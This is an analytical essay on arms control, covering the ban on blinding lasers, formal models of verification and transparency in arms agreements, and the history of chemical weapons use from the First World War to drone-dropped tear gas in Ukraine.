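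States must also take all feasible precautions to avoid blinding people with their other lasers, for instance by training soldiers. But the protocol leaves a good deal alone:

| Action | Position under the protocol |
|---|---|
| Using a weapon designed to blind the naked eye permanently | Forbidden |
| Selling or giving such a weapon to anyone | Forbidden |
| Researching, making or storing one | Allowed |
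| Dazzling people without lasting injury | Allowed |
| Measuring distances and guiding bombs | Allowed, with precautions |
| Blinding someone as a side effect of attacking optical equipment | Allowed |
| Aiming a laser at a soldier's binoculars | Disputed |

The last row matters because the LCMS and similar weapons would often have faced soldiers using binoculars or gunsights. A laser that destroys an electronic camera will pass through ordinary binoculars and destroy the eye behind them. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call such blindness a side effect, but the text does not settle the matter.

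Most delegations wanted a plain ban on blinding as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States refused, fearing that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges. Britain said that under the original draft it would have to restrict its ordinary lasers, which would make its other weapons less accurate. The German delegation replied that the concern should be for the possible victims.

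In a memorandum of November 1995, an American army lawyer tried to narrow the ban further by claiming that states had meant to outlaw only mass blinding and that a soldier could still lawfully blind a single enemy. Perry rejected this reading in May 1996 and added that the Pentagon did not intend to spend money developing weapons it could not use.

### Why the ban held

American officers had disagreed for years about how useful these weapons were. Army studies in the early 1980s called them "highly effective force multipliers". The Marine Corps ranked a laser weapon fourteenth among the 29 types of equipment it most needed for close combat, and the army planned to buy about 2,500 of the LCMS in a $275 million programme. But by 1995 the United States had spent more than $400 million on such weapons without fully fielding any. The army took two Stingrays to the Gulf War and never used them.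 In July 1995 it still had not worked out specific tactics for laser weapons.

Perry found little support among senior officers for blinding as a useful or decent method of warfare. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that "there were no ascertainable military requirements". This evidence may be biased. Human Rights Watch published much of it while campaigning for the ban, and Peters was its consultant. Officials who have just given up a weapon also have a reason to say they never needed it. Still, an army that badly wanted blinding lasers would probably have fielded some after twenty years of trying.

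The practical problems help to explain why it had not. A laser gunner needs a clear line of sight, and smoke or dust weakens the beam. The gunner may not know whether the target is blind or how far off the beam was, whereas a rifleman can usually see whether a shot has hit. By the 1990s American forces also had long-range guided weapons that could destroy a tank rather than just blind its crew. Most importantly, a soldier who can be blinded can usually be shot, so a blinding laser added little military value for an army that already had rifles and missiles.

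Some countries also had reason to fear the weapons more than they wanted them. The Marine Corps warned that enemy lasers could stop its troops from using binoculars or even looking towards the enemy. Such lasers might eventually cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* recounts that participants at the 1991 meeting of experts expected rich countries to keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. A military that relied heavily on optical equipment could therefore decide that it would be better off if nobody had blinding lasers.

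This explains why governments gave up little by agreeing to a ban, but not why they negotiated one. Governments often abandon disappointing weapons without a treaty, as the Pentagon did in 1983 and 1986. The campaign best explains the timing. Army lawyers concluded in 1988 that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful, and they took the same position in 1994. The Pentagon reversed its policy only after the Human Rights Watch report and the letters from Congress, and the LCMS probably did not become less useful in the five weeks between the contract of 31 August and the cancellation.

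The cancellation of the LCMS is also the best evidence for stigma, because the Pentagon gave up more than the text required. Perry's policy covered only weapons designed to blind "unenhanced vision". Human Rights Watch complained at the time that officials seemed to have chosen those words to protect the LCMS, which the officials described as a weapon against optical equipment. If the lawyers could have defended the weapon, embarrassment explains its cancellation better than the law does. But the weapon had few supporters, so modest embarrassment may have been enough.

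The exemptions support the view that military value decides whether arms control succeeds. Governments protected rangefinders, guidance systems and attacks on optical equipment, all of which armies valued, and gave up only weapons designed to blind people, for which they had good substitutes. Yet a rangefinder can blind a soldier as completely as one of those weapons. If horror at blindness alone had decided the outcome, the negotiators would have accepted the broader ban that most delegations wanted.

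### Is it better to be blind than dead?

American delegates repeatedly argued that it is better to blind a soldier than to kill one. An essay on the law and security website Just Security gives the fullest version of this argument. It notes that an army may lawfully burn an enemy to death with a laser but may not use one designed to blind him. It also disputes the ICRC's claim that blind people can hardly work or live independently, and adds that medicine may one day restore their sight. On this view, a treaty that locks in the science and emotions of one moment can force armies to kill people they might have disabled.

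One of the essay's examples concerns tear gas, which police may use but armies may not use in combat. In 1991, when Iraqi soldiers stayed in their trenches and fought, American troops lawfully buried them alive using tanks fitted with ploughs.

The argument depends on whether blinding would replace killing. Human Rights Watch thought blinding would more often make killing easier, since a blinded soldier cannot take cover or shoot back. Colonel Sam Gardiner, a Pentagon consultant, said non-lethal weapons would have played a similar role in the Gulf War by halting enemy troops so that ordinary weapons could kill them. McCall adds that a pilot dazzled at high speed and low altitude is quite likely to die anyway.

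The alternative to being blinded may be a wound rather than death. Peters notes that conventional weapons such as rifles kill about a quarter of the people they injure, and that about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days. So the fair comparison for a hundred soldiers is between a hundred people with permanent eye injuries and roughly 25 dead and 75 wounded, many of whom will recover. People can reasonably disagree about which is worse, but "better blind than dead" leaves out the wounded who survive.

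Just Security's argument is more convincing for peacekeeping, where troops often want to stop people without killing them. Brigadier General Jack Nix, of the US Army Infantry School, thought that many American lasers "would be ideal for these missions". But the protocol allows lasers that only dazzle or warn, and American forces used a visible laser to deter potential attackers when they covered the withdrawal of UN troops from Somalia. The ban deprives peacekeepers of a useful weapon only if permanent blinding achieves something that dazzling cannot, or if nobody can build a reliably safe dazzler. In the 1990s, some laser specialists doubted that anyone could build one.

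### Compliance since 1995

By July 2024, 110 of the 127 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had joined the protocol, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. Twenty years after the protocol was adopted, Human Rights Watch wrote that nobody, including states outside it, had produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict. The claim about production is too strong if it covers prototypes, since several American weapons had reached that stage before the ban and Norinco had been offering the ZM-87 for sale. But no army is known to have adopted blinding as a regular way of fighting.

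Lasers aimed at aircrews and ships are a separate problem that dates back to the Cold War. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to avoid dangerous uses of lasers near each other's forces in peacetime. Four reported incidents between Soviet ships and American aircraft occurred that October and November, before the agreement took effect, and one injured a crew member's eyes.

Such incidents have continued. In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard said that a Chinese coast guard ship had shone a laser at one of its vessels in the South China Sea and temporarily blinded crew members on the bridge. China replied that its crew had used hand-held devices to measure distance and speed and to signal directions. In November 2025 the British defence secretary, John Healey, said that the Russian ship *Yantar* had directed lasers at the pilots of British military aircraft.

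Neither government alleged permanent blindness, and neither incident took place in a war between the countries involved, so the incidents are not clear violations of the protocol. They suggest that crews can drive off an aircraft or a ship by dazzling people. Dazzling is a lawful substitute for blinding, which makes the ban easier to keep. The Chinese explanation also shows that a violation would be hard to prove, because a rangefinder and a weapon can produce much the same beam.

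### The five questions

Officials at the time saw little military value in blinding lasers, mostly because other weapons did the same job. They recorded judgements about whether the lasers were worth having at all, but almost none about whether the thousandth would add less than the hundredth. The case is therefore better evidence that states give up weapons of low value than that the shape of the value curve affects whether arms control succeeds.

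Nobody checks compliance with the protocol. Ten states wanted it to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. Austria's proposal for consultations about suspected breaches also lapsed, largely for lack of time. Doctors would probably notice if many soldiers arrived with burnt retinas, but they could not tell whether the laser had been designed to blind. The ban has lasted without inspectors, which counts against the idea that limits always need them. But a state would gain so little by cheating that the lack of inspectors has hardly been tested.

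Campaigners largely created the stigma against blinding lasers. In 1986 most governments had no particular view on using lasers to blind people. By 1995 the American defence secretary had disowned a weapon that his own army's lawyers had approved. The case is unusually clear evidence that organised disapproval can change a government's policy, at least when the government gives up little by changing it.

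Dozens of states took part in the negotiations, and because the protocol needed consensus, a single objector could probably have stopped it. But a small group of the most interested states worked out the central articles and presented them to the rest as the only possible wording. Before the conference, China had not said whether it would support a ban. It then agreed to negotiate, and opposed one German draft as too weak because it would not have covered a soldier who blinded people on his own initiative.

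Behaviour changed, though not by much. Without the campaign, the army would probably have received its 50 LCMS weapons and might have bought the other 2,450. It might also have cancelled the programme a few years later, as it had cancelled others. The countries that signed kept their laser rangefinders, their laser-guided bombs and the right to use lasers to dazzle.

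## The view that what can be checked decides

Two rivals in an arms race often end up evenly matched but poorer, so both should prefer an agreement that preserves that balance for less money. But such agreements are uncommon. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often refuse inspection because inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. The usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, does not account for these refusals, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. If they are right, the success of a limit depends heavily on whether rivals can check compliance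 without learning too much else.

### How much openness a deal needs

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states dividing something they both want, such as territory. One state might build a new weapon, and the other watches it. In each round, the watcher either offers a division or takes a step that uses up resources, such as going to war or building up its own forces. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to try to build the weapon. If it succeeds, the watcher knows at once, and the first state can demand a larger share from then on. If it fails, the watcher may or may not notice the attempt.

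In a deal, the first state gives up the weapon and the watcher offers it a better share in return. Both can gain, because they avoid the costs of arming and conflict. Without the small discount for delay between rounds, the first state will keep the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in one round and τ is the chance that the watcher notices a failed one. S is what the two states save by having the deal, G is what the weapon would gain the cheat compared with being punished, and k is the cost of an attempt. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

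Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 20 and k is 5. The watcher must notice at least 17 percent of failed attempts if the weapon is worth 100 to the cheat, and at least 44 percent if it is worth 150. Military value therefore matters in this model too, because it determines how good the monitoring has to be. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating would change the balance of power less.

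Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If the watcher's spies and satellites can meet it alone, the two states can make a "closed" deal without inspectors. Otherwise they need an "open" deal, in which the first state cooperates with the monitoring. But openness also improves the watcher's prospects in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point the watcher would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this upper limit on openness the security requirement.

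A deal is possible anywhere between these two limits. If the watcher must notice 44 percent of failed attempts and the first state can safely allow 60 percent, any level from 44 to 60 percent would work. If the first state can safely allow only 30 percent, the states cannot limit the weapon worth 150, but they could still limit the one worth 100.

In the model, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, if inspectors learned nothing useful except whether the state was complying. With good enough monitoring, a state that cheated would be no better placed than if there had never been a deal, and it would lose its share of the savings. The result assumes that an attempt rarely succeeds in a single round and that the watcher can always offer enough to make restraint worthwhile.

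### Iraq, Britain and the missiles in Europe

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most persuasive case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet continued to obstruct UN inspectors. Nearly all of this happened at sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the facilities of the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes but also protected Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq had a strong reason to keep inspectors out even with no weapons to hide.

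Britain had reason to refuse inspections of its forces in the early 1930s because they would have exposed its weakness. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Ministers worried that France would see how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth. This differs a little from the danger in the model, because Britain was more afraid of losing an ally's confidence than of a French attack.

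The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, shows how better inspection methods can help. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. American officials later proposed inspecting only one production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their military was mainly protecting its own bureaucracy. Because the new sensor and the change in Soviet politics both helped, the treaty does not show what better inspection would have achieved by itself.

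### Which technologies are hard to check

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe ask why this problem is worse for some technologies than others. Almost every military technology is related to a civilian one, so they classify technologies by two features of that relationship.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where they put it and how fast they can convert the civilian version. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned weapons.

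Integration is how extensively a technology is used throughout the armed forces and the civilian economy. The more widely a state uses it, the more an inspector can learn about things other than the technology itself. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, because the same plants can make reactor fuel and material for bombs, but the technology is not highly integrated. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but did not raise wider military concerns.

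Vaynman and Volpe looked for every weapon and delivery vehicle that states have used since the industrial revolution. Their sources included studies of military revolutions, government lists of critical technologies and the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They left out components, such as semiconductors, and general technologies, such as electricity. Including these would have made the theory look better, because nobody has limited them, but Vaynman and Volpe admit that states had little reason to want limits.

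Their final list had 24 technologies. Five had changed enough to count as two cases each, for a total of 29 cases. They scored both features as high or low in each case, sometimes scoring military and civilian integration separately, and then studied what governments had agreed or failed to agree. The last column below counts the cases in which the researchers found an agreement.

| Technology | Prediction | Examples | Cases with an agreement |
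|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, little integrated | Best prospects | Long-range rockets since 1970 | 2 of 2 |
| Hard to distinguish, little integrated | Possible, with intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities | Nuclear technology | 3 of 6 |
| Easy to distinguish, highly integrated | Possible, with restricted inspections or none | Warships, aircraft | 16 of 16 |
| Hard to distinguish, highly integrated | A "dead zone" where agreements fail | Cyber weapons, recent drones | 1 of 5 |

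Vaynman and Volpe rate the support for their theory as strong in 23 cases, moderate in one and neutral in five. Most of that support seems to come from distinguishability. States reached agreements in all 18 cases where the technology was easy to distinguish, but in only 4 of the 11 where it was not. The evidence that integration affects whether states agree is much weaker, since it rests on the difference, among those 11, between agreements in three cases out of six and in one out of five.

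Some of the "strong" ratings are generous. Governments considered limits on cyber weapons, drones and space weapons. Vaynman and Volpe also count motor vehicles as strong support, but they record no attempt to limit them, perhaps because nobody wanted to. They rate lasers the same way because states relied on their own means of monitoring, although the ban on blinding lasers has no verification provisions. Their score reflects how easily outsiders can tell military lasers from civilian ones, but the ban depends on telling one military laser from another.

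A larger problem is that states can reach an agreement without restraining themselves. The only agreement in the dead zone is the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union violated. Some of the others require very little. For example, states report arms transfers to the UN arms register voluntarily.

Vaynman and Volpe discuss military value as a rival explanation, but argue that it cannot explain why states fail to limit expensive or destabilising weapons when both sides would benefit. They also discuss uncertainty about future technology, which flexible agreements can accommodate, and they think it may well be true that rivals must be roughly equal before they will negotiate. But they assume that all these factors stay equal, and they do not score the military value of each weapon. Their results can therefore show that checking matters, but not that it matters more than military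 value.

### When detection is slow

The contest model used earlier to compare caps, in which m measures how decisive a lead is, can also include how quickly a rival detects cheating. In the earlier comparison, the rival noticed the cheat's build-up from 1 unit to 1.5 after one round and then ended the deal.

Suppose the rival notices only after three rounds. The cheat collects its gain three times. Each round counts 0.7 as much as the one before, so the total gain is 1 + 0.7 + 0.49, or 2.19, times the gain from a single round. The punishment also starts two rounds later, so the future loss falls from 23.3 to 11.4.

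| Rounds before the rival notices | Future loss | Gain if m = 0.5 | Gain if m = 1 | Gain if m = 3 | Cap holds up to an m of about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3 | 5.1 | 10.0 | 27.1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 8.6 | 17.0 | 46.1 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 11.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 12.8 | 25.3 | 68.8 | 0.31 |

With a delay of three rounds, the cap barely holds when m is 0.5, because the gain of 11.1 is just below the loss of 11.4. When m is 1, the gain is 21.9 and the cap fails, although it held comfortably when the rival noticed after one round. A flatter value curve can therefore make up for slower detection, and faster detection can make up for a steeper curve. If the rival could respond before the extra half unit became useful, the cap would hold at any m.

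These figures are for a cheating state that stops at 1.5 units. If it added another half unit in each round, it would have 2.5 by the third and gain 16.6 in total, even when m is 0.5, which would break the deal. Slow detection is therefore most dangerous with weapons that a state can build quickly. Battleships took years to build, so other navies had time to notice and respond.

### What inspection cannot do

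People who think military value decides the outcome can point out that some limits have lasted without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe list eight kinds of technology, including warships, machine guns and lasers, that states limited without cooperating on monitoring. Rivals could check some of these limits from outside. For example, spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship. But nobody could check the ban on blinding lasers that way. Vaynman and Volpe also concede that the United States accepted a ban on germ weapons without inspections partly because it saw little military benefit in the weapons, and so expected the Soviet Union to have little reason to cheat.

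Inspection also cannot make a state want a limit. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies both theories to the monitoring of AI training and warns, "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* likewise notes that enforcement matters only once both sides are open to a deal in principle.

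Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state that expects to win an arms race should prefer to get what it wants without paying for the race, so its rival can offer concessions in return for restraint. This works in theory, but the weaker side must give up in advance some of what it expects to lose, which few governments would find easy to defend at home. They also assume that the stronger state would build the weapon without a deal. They set aside the opposite case as uninteresting, because a state that does not want a weapon needs no treaty to stop it. But many of the bans that Royse and Watts studied seem close to that case.

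How much checking is enough also depends partly on how much a government wants an agreement. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Later that year they signed a treaty that banned all tests except underground ones, the kind that needed inspections. This supports the view that checking decides. But Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. A government that wanted to go on testing could always demand more inspections than its rival would allow.

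### Evidence that could separate the two views

The two views lead to different predictions only when a weapon has low marginal value and is hard to check, or has high marginal value and is easy to check.

| | Rivals can check | Rivals cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| **More capability adds little** | Both views: the limit holds | Value view: it holds. Checking view: it fails |
| **More capability adds a lot** | Value view: it fails. Checking view: it holds | Both views: the limit fails |

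The ban on blinding lasers, which held although nobody could check compliance, gives the value view weak support. The best evidence for the checking view would be a lasting limit on something easy to count, such as battleships or missiles in silos, at a time when military planners still expected a large advantage from having more. Documents from the time would also have to show what the countries' intelligence services thought they could see.

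An even better case would be a weapon that became easier to check while its value stayed the same. Long-range missiles seem at first to fit. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on them, but it could not reliably tell Soviet missiles from space rockets, which used the same boosters and launch sites. It asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos and launched larger space rockets from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and in 1972 the two countries agreed to limit their missiles.

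Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change mainly to the visible difference between the two kinds of rocket, while Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. The Soviet Union had also caught up with the United States, so it could accept a limit without staying behind, and an additional missile may have become less valuable to each side. Because all these changes came within a few years, we cannot tell from the 1972 agreement which mattered most.

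## Chemical weapons: useless, deterred or taboo

Governments have limited chemical weapons three times, and each limit went further than the last. At The Hague in 1899, they agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened cylinders holding 150 tons of chlorine and let the wind carry it into French trenches. Both sides were soon firing gas in shells. Their excuse was that the shells could also injure people by bursting, so spreading gas was not their sole object. The two sides used about 124,000 metric tons of chemicals during the First World War, causing a million casualties, 90,000 of them fatal, according to Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise) of Chemical Weapons* (2018).

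The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned any use of gas in war. But the great powers that ratified it reserved the right to use gas against states that used it first or were outside the treaty, so in practice they had only promised not to use gas first against one another.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which took effect in 1997, also bans making and holding the weapons. Its 193 members must declare and destroy their stocks, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that they do. Russia says it has destroyed everything it declared, and the United States finished destroying its stockpile in 2023. The convention also forbids using riot-control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare.

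Only a few of the roughly 200 wars between 1918 and 1990 involved poison gas. Its use may be rare because gas does little for a modern army, because armies fear the enemy would use it in return, or because governments are ashamed to use it.

### Gas against an army that moves

In *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, a post on his blog ACOUP, the historian Bret Devereaux argues that gas has almost no use for a modern army. He draws on the political scientist Stephen Biddle's idea of a "modern system" of fighting, in which troops survive by hiding and win by moving faster than the enemy can react. Armies that lack the training or equipment for this dig in and fight from fixed positions. Devereaux argues that gas still has some use when two of these static armies fight each other.

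Part of his argument concerns quantity. In 1995 members of a Japanese cult released about five litres of sarin, a nerve agent, on the crowded Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and injuring about a thousand. But an army cannot count on finding its enemy crowded into an enclosed space. *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection* (Meselson 1990) estimates that on open ground, an attacker needs about a ton of sarin to cause heavy casualties among unprotected people across one square kilometre, or five tons of mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs. A ton of sarin fills about 300 heavy artillery shells. Wind, temperature and terrain can change the amount needed by a factor of ten or more.

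Protection is also cheap. Devereaux puts a modern American gas mask at about $270 and a protective suit at about $200, compared with about $700 for a rifle. Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, says a mask, suit, gloves and overboots give essentially complete protection against every known chemical agent. Soldiers have nothing comparable against blast or shell fragments.

Gas can also hinder the attacker. Mustard gas can keep ground dangerous for days, so an army that uses it to break the enemy's line must cross the contaminated area or go around it. Sarin disperses quickly, but it is expensive and hard to store.

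### Why more gas adds little

These points imply diminishing returns. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 soldiers occupy a target area, and each ton of gas disables half of the unprotected soldiers who are still unhurt. In one case nobody has a mask, and in the other 950 soldiers put theirs on in time.

| Ton of gas | Soldiers it disables if nobody has a mask | Soldiers it disables if 950 have masks |
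|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 25 |
| Second | 250 | about 13 |
| Third | 125 | about 6 |
| Fourth | about 63 | about 3 |

Returns diminish in both columns because each additional ton reaches fewer people who are still uninjured. High explosive would show a similar decline. But masks also lower the maximum number of people gas can disable, so no quantity of it can disable more than 50 of the masked force.

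Gas harms people only above a certain dose, so a small or badly planned attack may injure nobody, whereas even one fragmentation shell is dangerous. Gas therefore has little military value until enough of it is used. Beyond that threshold, its value rises steeply if the enemy is unprotected, but flattens once the enemy has masks.

Gas can still help an attacker by forcing the enemy to wear protective clothing. Scharre and Lamberth think this burden suggests that gas is more useful than its rare use implies. Meselson agrees that the burden can matter in hot weather, when wearing the full American outfit is about equivalent to a temperature increase of 10 degrees Fahrenheit. But he found that in cool or temperate weather, trained units carried out their missions in field exercises almost as well as usual. Beyond a small stockpile, more shells also add little to this benefit, because soldiers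 who expect gas must wear the same suit whether the enemy has a hundred shells or ten thousand.

### Gas and shells in the First World War

Devereaux says the casualty figures from the First World War clearly show that a ton of high explosive was more effective than a ton of mustard gas. But Meselson compared German ammunition purchases with British casualties in 1917 and 1918, and found that gas shells and explosive shells caused about equal numbers of casualties. Gas looks even more effective in American records, but a 1926 study by the army's medical department blamed most of the recorded gas cases on malingering.

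The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate deaths from injuries, because gas was ineffective at killing soldiers but reasonably effective at putting them in hospital. Mustard gas killed only 2 or 3 percent of its British and American casualties. An essay from the Cato Institute estimates that conventional wounds were 10 to 12 times more likely to be fatal, and that armies used more than a ton of gas for each person it killed.

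Even so, the casualties had little military effect. Gas mostly injured men sitting in trenches, and mustard took hours to disable them. When infantry left the trenches to attack, the defenders stopped them with machine guns and artillery. Only Germany had mustard gas from the summer of 1917 until the last weeks of the war, and Meselson finds that this advantage had no evident effect on the fighting. The official British history concluded that gas "made war uncomfortable, to no purpose".

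Meselson doubts that the ban stopped armies from developing better gases, because chemists in several countries had screened hundreds of thousands of substances since 1915 without finding anything better than the existing nerve and blister agents. The Soviet Union did develop a more toxic family, the Novichok agents, by the mid-1970s, but greater toxicity helps an attacker only if the agent gets past the defender's mask and suit.

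Government purchases are harder to reconcile with the idea that gas is useless. In the 1960s, influential studies for the US Army concluded that chemical weapons caused far fewer casualties than conventional weapons among well-protected troops. President Nixon renounced first use in 1969. Yet the United States was again making chemical shells in 1990, and both superpowers then held tens of thousands of tons of agent. Devereaux thinks they were looking for a use for a weapon they already had. They may instead have wanted gas mainly to deter the other side from using it, in which case low battlefield value is only part of the explanation.

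### Fear of reprisal in the Second World War

Both sides in Europe made huge quantities of gas during the Second World War but never used it on the battlefield there. The usual explanation is that each feared retaliation. Churchill in 1942 and Roosevelt in 1943 publicly promised to retaliate in kind, threatening massive gas attacks on or near cities rather than at the front.

Meselson argues that military planners had already lost interest in gas for another reason: they doubted it would be more useful than other weapons. In 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting England, Churchill asked his Joint Planning Staff whether gas might help against the launches. They answered that it was unlikely to be more effective than high explosive. General Hermann Ochsner, who had commanded Germany's chemical troops, told British interrogators after the war that the Germans had not considered gas useful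 compared with other munitions. In 1949 he wrote for the US Army that gas in Germany's V-weapons would have caused fewer casualties than explosive, because British civilians had masks.

The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave American officers similar advice in 1940. He told them that gas was unlikely to replace high explosive in the bombing of London, since everyone there had a mask and knew how to use it. Roosevelt's threat three years later shows that the American government nevertheless took the danger of German or Japanese gas seriously.

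Ochsner's evidence calls for some caution, because a captured general had good reason to play down his interest in poison gas. The British reply of 1944 is more convincing, because the planners were advising their own prime minister in the middle of the war. If Churchill's question meant that he was seriously considering gas, neither shame nor fear of reprisal had completely ruled it out for him.

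Devereaux doubts that fear of escalation could have restrained governments in a war that already included death squads and the bombing of cities. He especially doubts that it restrained Stalin when German troops were close to Moscow. But a government already suffering terribly can still fear something worse, and in 1944 Allied bombers could reach German cities almost at will.

Germany never used its nerve agents in the war, and this is the hardest fact for the value view to explain. German chemists had discovered sarin and two similar agents, and the Allies did not learn of them until Germany surrendered. A losing army with a secret and far deadlier gas had strong reason to look for a use for it. Fear of Allied retaliation explains this restraint at least as well as Ochsner's low opinion of gas does. For most of the war, though, the two explanations can't be separated, because each side had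 both masks to blunt a gas attack and gas to retaliate with.

### Iraq and Syria

After 1918, armies mostly used gas on people who could neither protect themselves nor retaliate with gas. Italian forces dropped mustard bombs on Ethiopians, many of whom had no shoes, in 1935 and 1936. Japan used gas in China, and Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s. Meselson points out that in each of these wars the troops under attack had no masks at first. Those troops also had little or no gas of their own, so the cases fit the reprisal view as well as the value view.

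Iraq began using mustard gas and nerve agents extensively against Iran in 1983. Its attempt at a war of movement had failed, and it turned to gas to stop massed infantry attacks by Iranians, some of whom had neither masks nor rifles. Iran says it treated 60,000 soldiers for exposure. According to other Iranian reports cited by the Cato Institute, 27,000 people had been gassed by March 1987, of whom only 262 died. Meselson judges that gas had at most a minor effect on the war's outcome, and that Iran's shortage of tanks, artillery and aircraft mattered far more.

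Iraq also gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988. The Carnegie Council says the attack killed up to 5,000 people. The Cato Institute doubts that figure, noting that the attackers also used explosives and that journalists who arrived soon afterwards saw at most hundreds of bodies. Other governments did little in response to either campaign. The United States, which was hostile to Iran, criticised Iraq only mildly, and some American officials suggested that Iran might have been responsible for Halabja.

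In August 2013, Bashar al-Assad's forces killed more than 1,000 people with sarin in the Damascus suburb of East Ghouta. President Obama had called using chemical weapons a "red line" and threatened air strikes. Russia then arranged a deal under which Syria joined the convention and gave up its declared stocks. The attacks continued, often with chlorine, which the convention allows in industry but not as a weapon. A sarin attack in Idlib province killed 83 people in 2017, so Syria had either hidden some of its nerve agent or made more.

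Devereaux explains the Syrian attacks by the weakness of the regime's army. It had few modern bombs and too few soldiers to storm cities quickly, so its alternative to gas was barrels filled with explosive and scrap metal. Gas can therefore be quite useful to an army that lacks good alternatives.

The deal removed the regime's declared stocks, which left it relying more on chlorine, a weaker agent that it could get from ordinary industry. But the regime kept gassing people, and by 2018 one estimate put the total at 50 or more attacks.

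### Tear gas and drones in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a harder test, because both countries belong to the convention and have large, well-armed forces. Ukraine says that Russian troops seldom used chemicals in 2022 and used them more often when they did not win quickly. The *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine* (2026), from the Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW, reports that in late 2023 Russian forces introduced a new gas grenade, the RG-Vo, which they drop from drones to drive soldiers out of shelters.

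Ukraine had counted 9,000 such incidents by July 2025, 12,500 by March 2026 and 14,000 by November 2026. If the counts are consistent, Russian forces made roughly 3,500 attacks in the eight months to March 2026 and 1,500 in the next eight. The pace may therefore have slowed, although each figure is a minimum and Ukraine may not record every attack promptly. Troops needed medical attention in about 3,000 of the 14,000 incidents, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026).

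The gas itself rarely kills. By July 2025, Ukraine had attributed at least three deaths directly to it, about one for every 3,000 attacks. But the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025) says the gas has caused many more casualties indirectly, by forcing soldiers into the open, where conventional weapons can kill them.

OPCW teams have confirmed part of this account. In February 2025, Ukrainian border guards near the village of Mariivka intercepted the video feed of a drone carrying two RG-Vo grenades and shot it down about 30 metres from their position. Two laboratories independently found the tear gas CS in the grenades and in the soil and plants beside them, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025). The OPCW had also found CS in samples from a trench in 2024 and from incidents that October.

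The OPCW's teams did not make these visits to establish where the grenades came from, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. In November 2026 Ukraine circulated its own investigation, which concluded that a Russian drone had dropped a CS grenade on a border post near Illinka on 20 September 2024. The OPCW judged that the Ukrainian investigators had met its standards for handling evidence, but it has not attributed the full range of reported attacks to Russia. *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026), published by Meanwhile in Ukraine, reports that Ukrainian prosecutors have named a Russian colonel, Petr Popov, as a suspect and allege that troops under his orders dropped at least seven gas grenades in the area.

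Russia denies using banned munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. Russia's envoy said the Ukrainian report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Ukraine says its forces use no riot-control agents.

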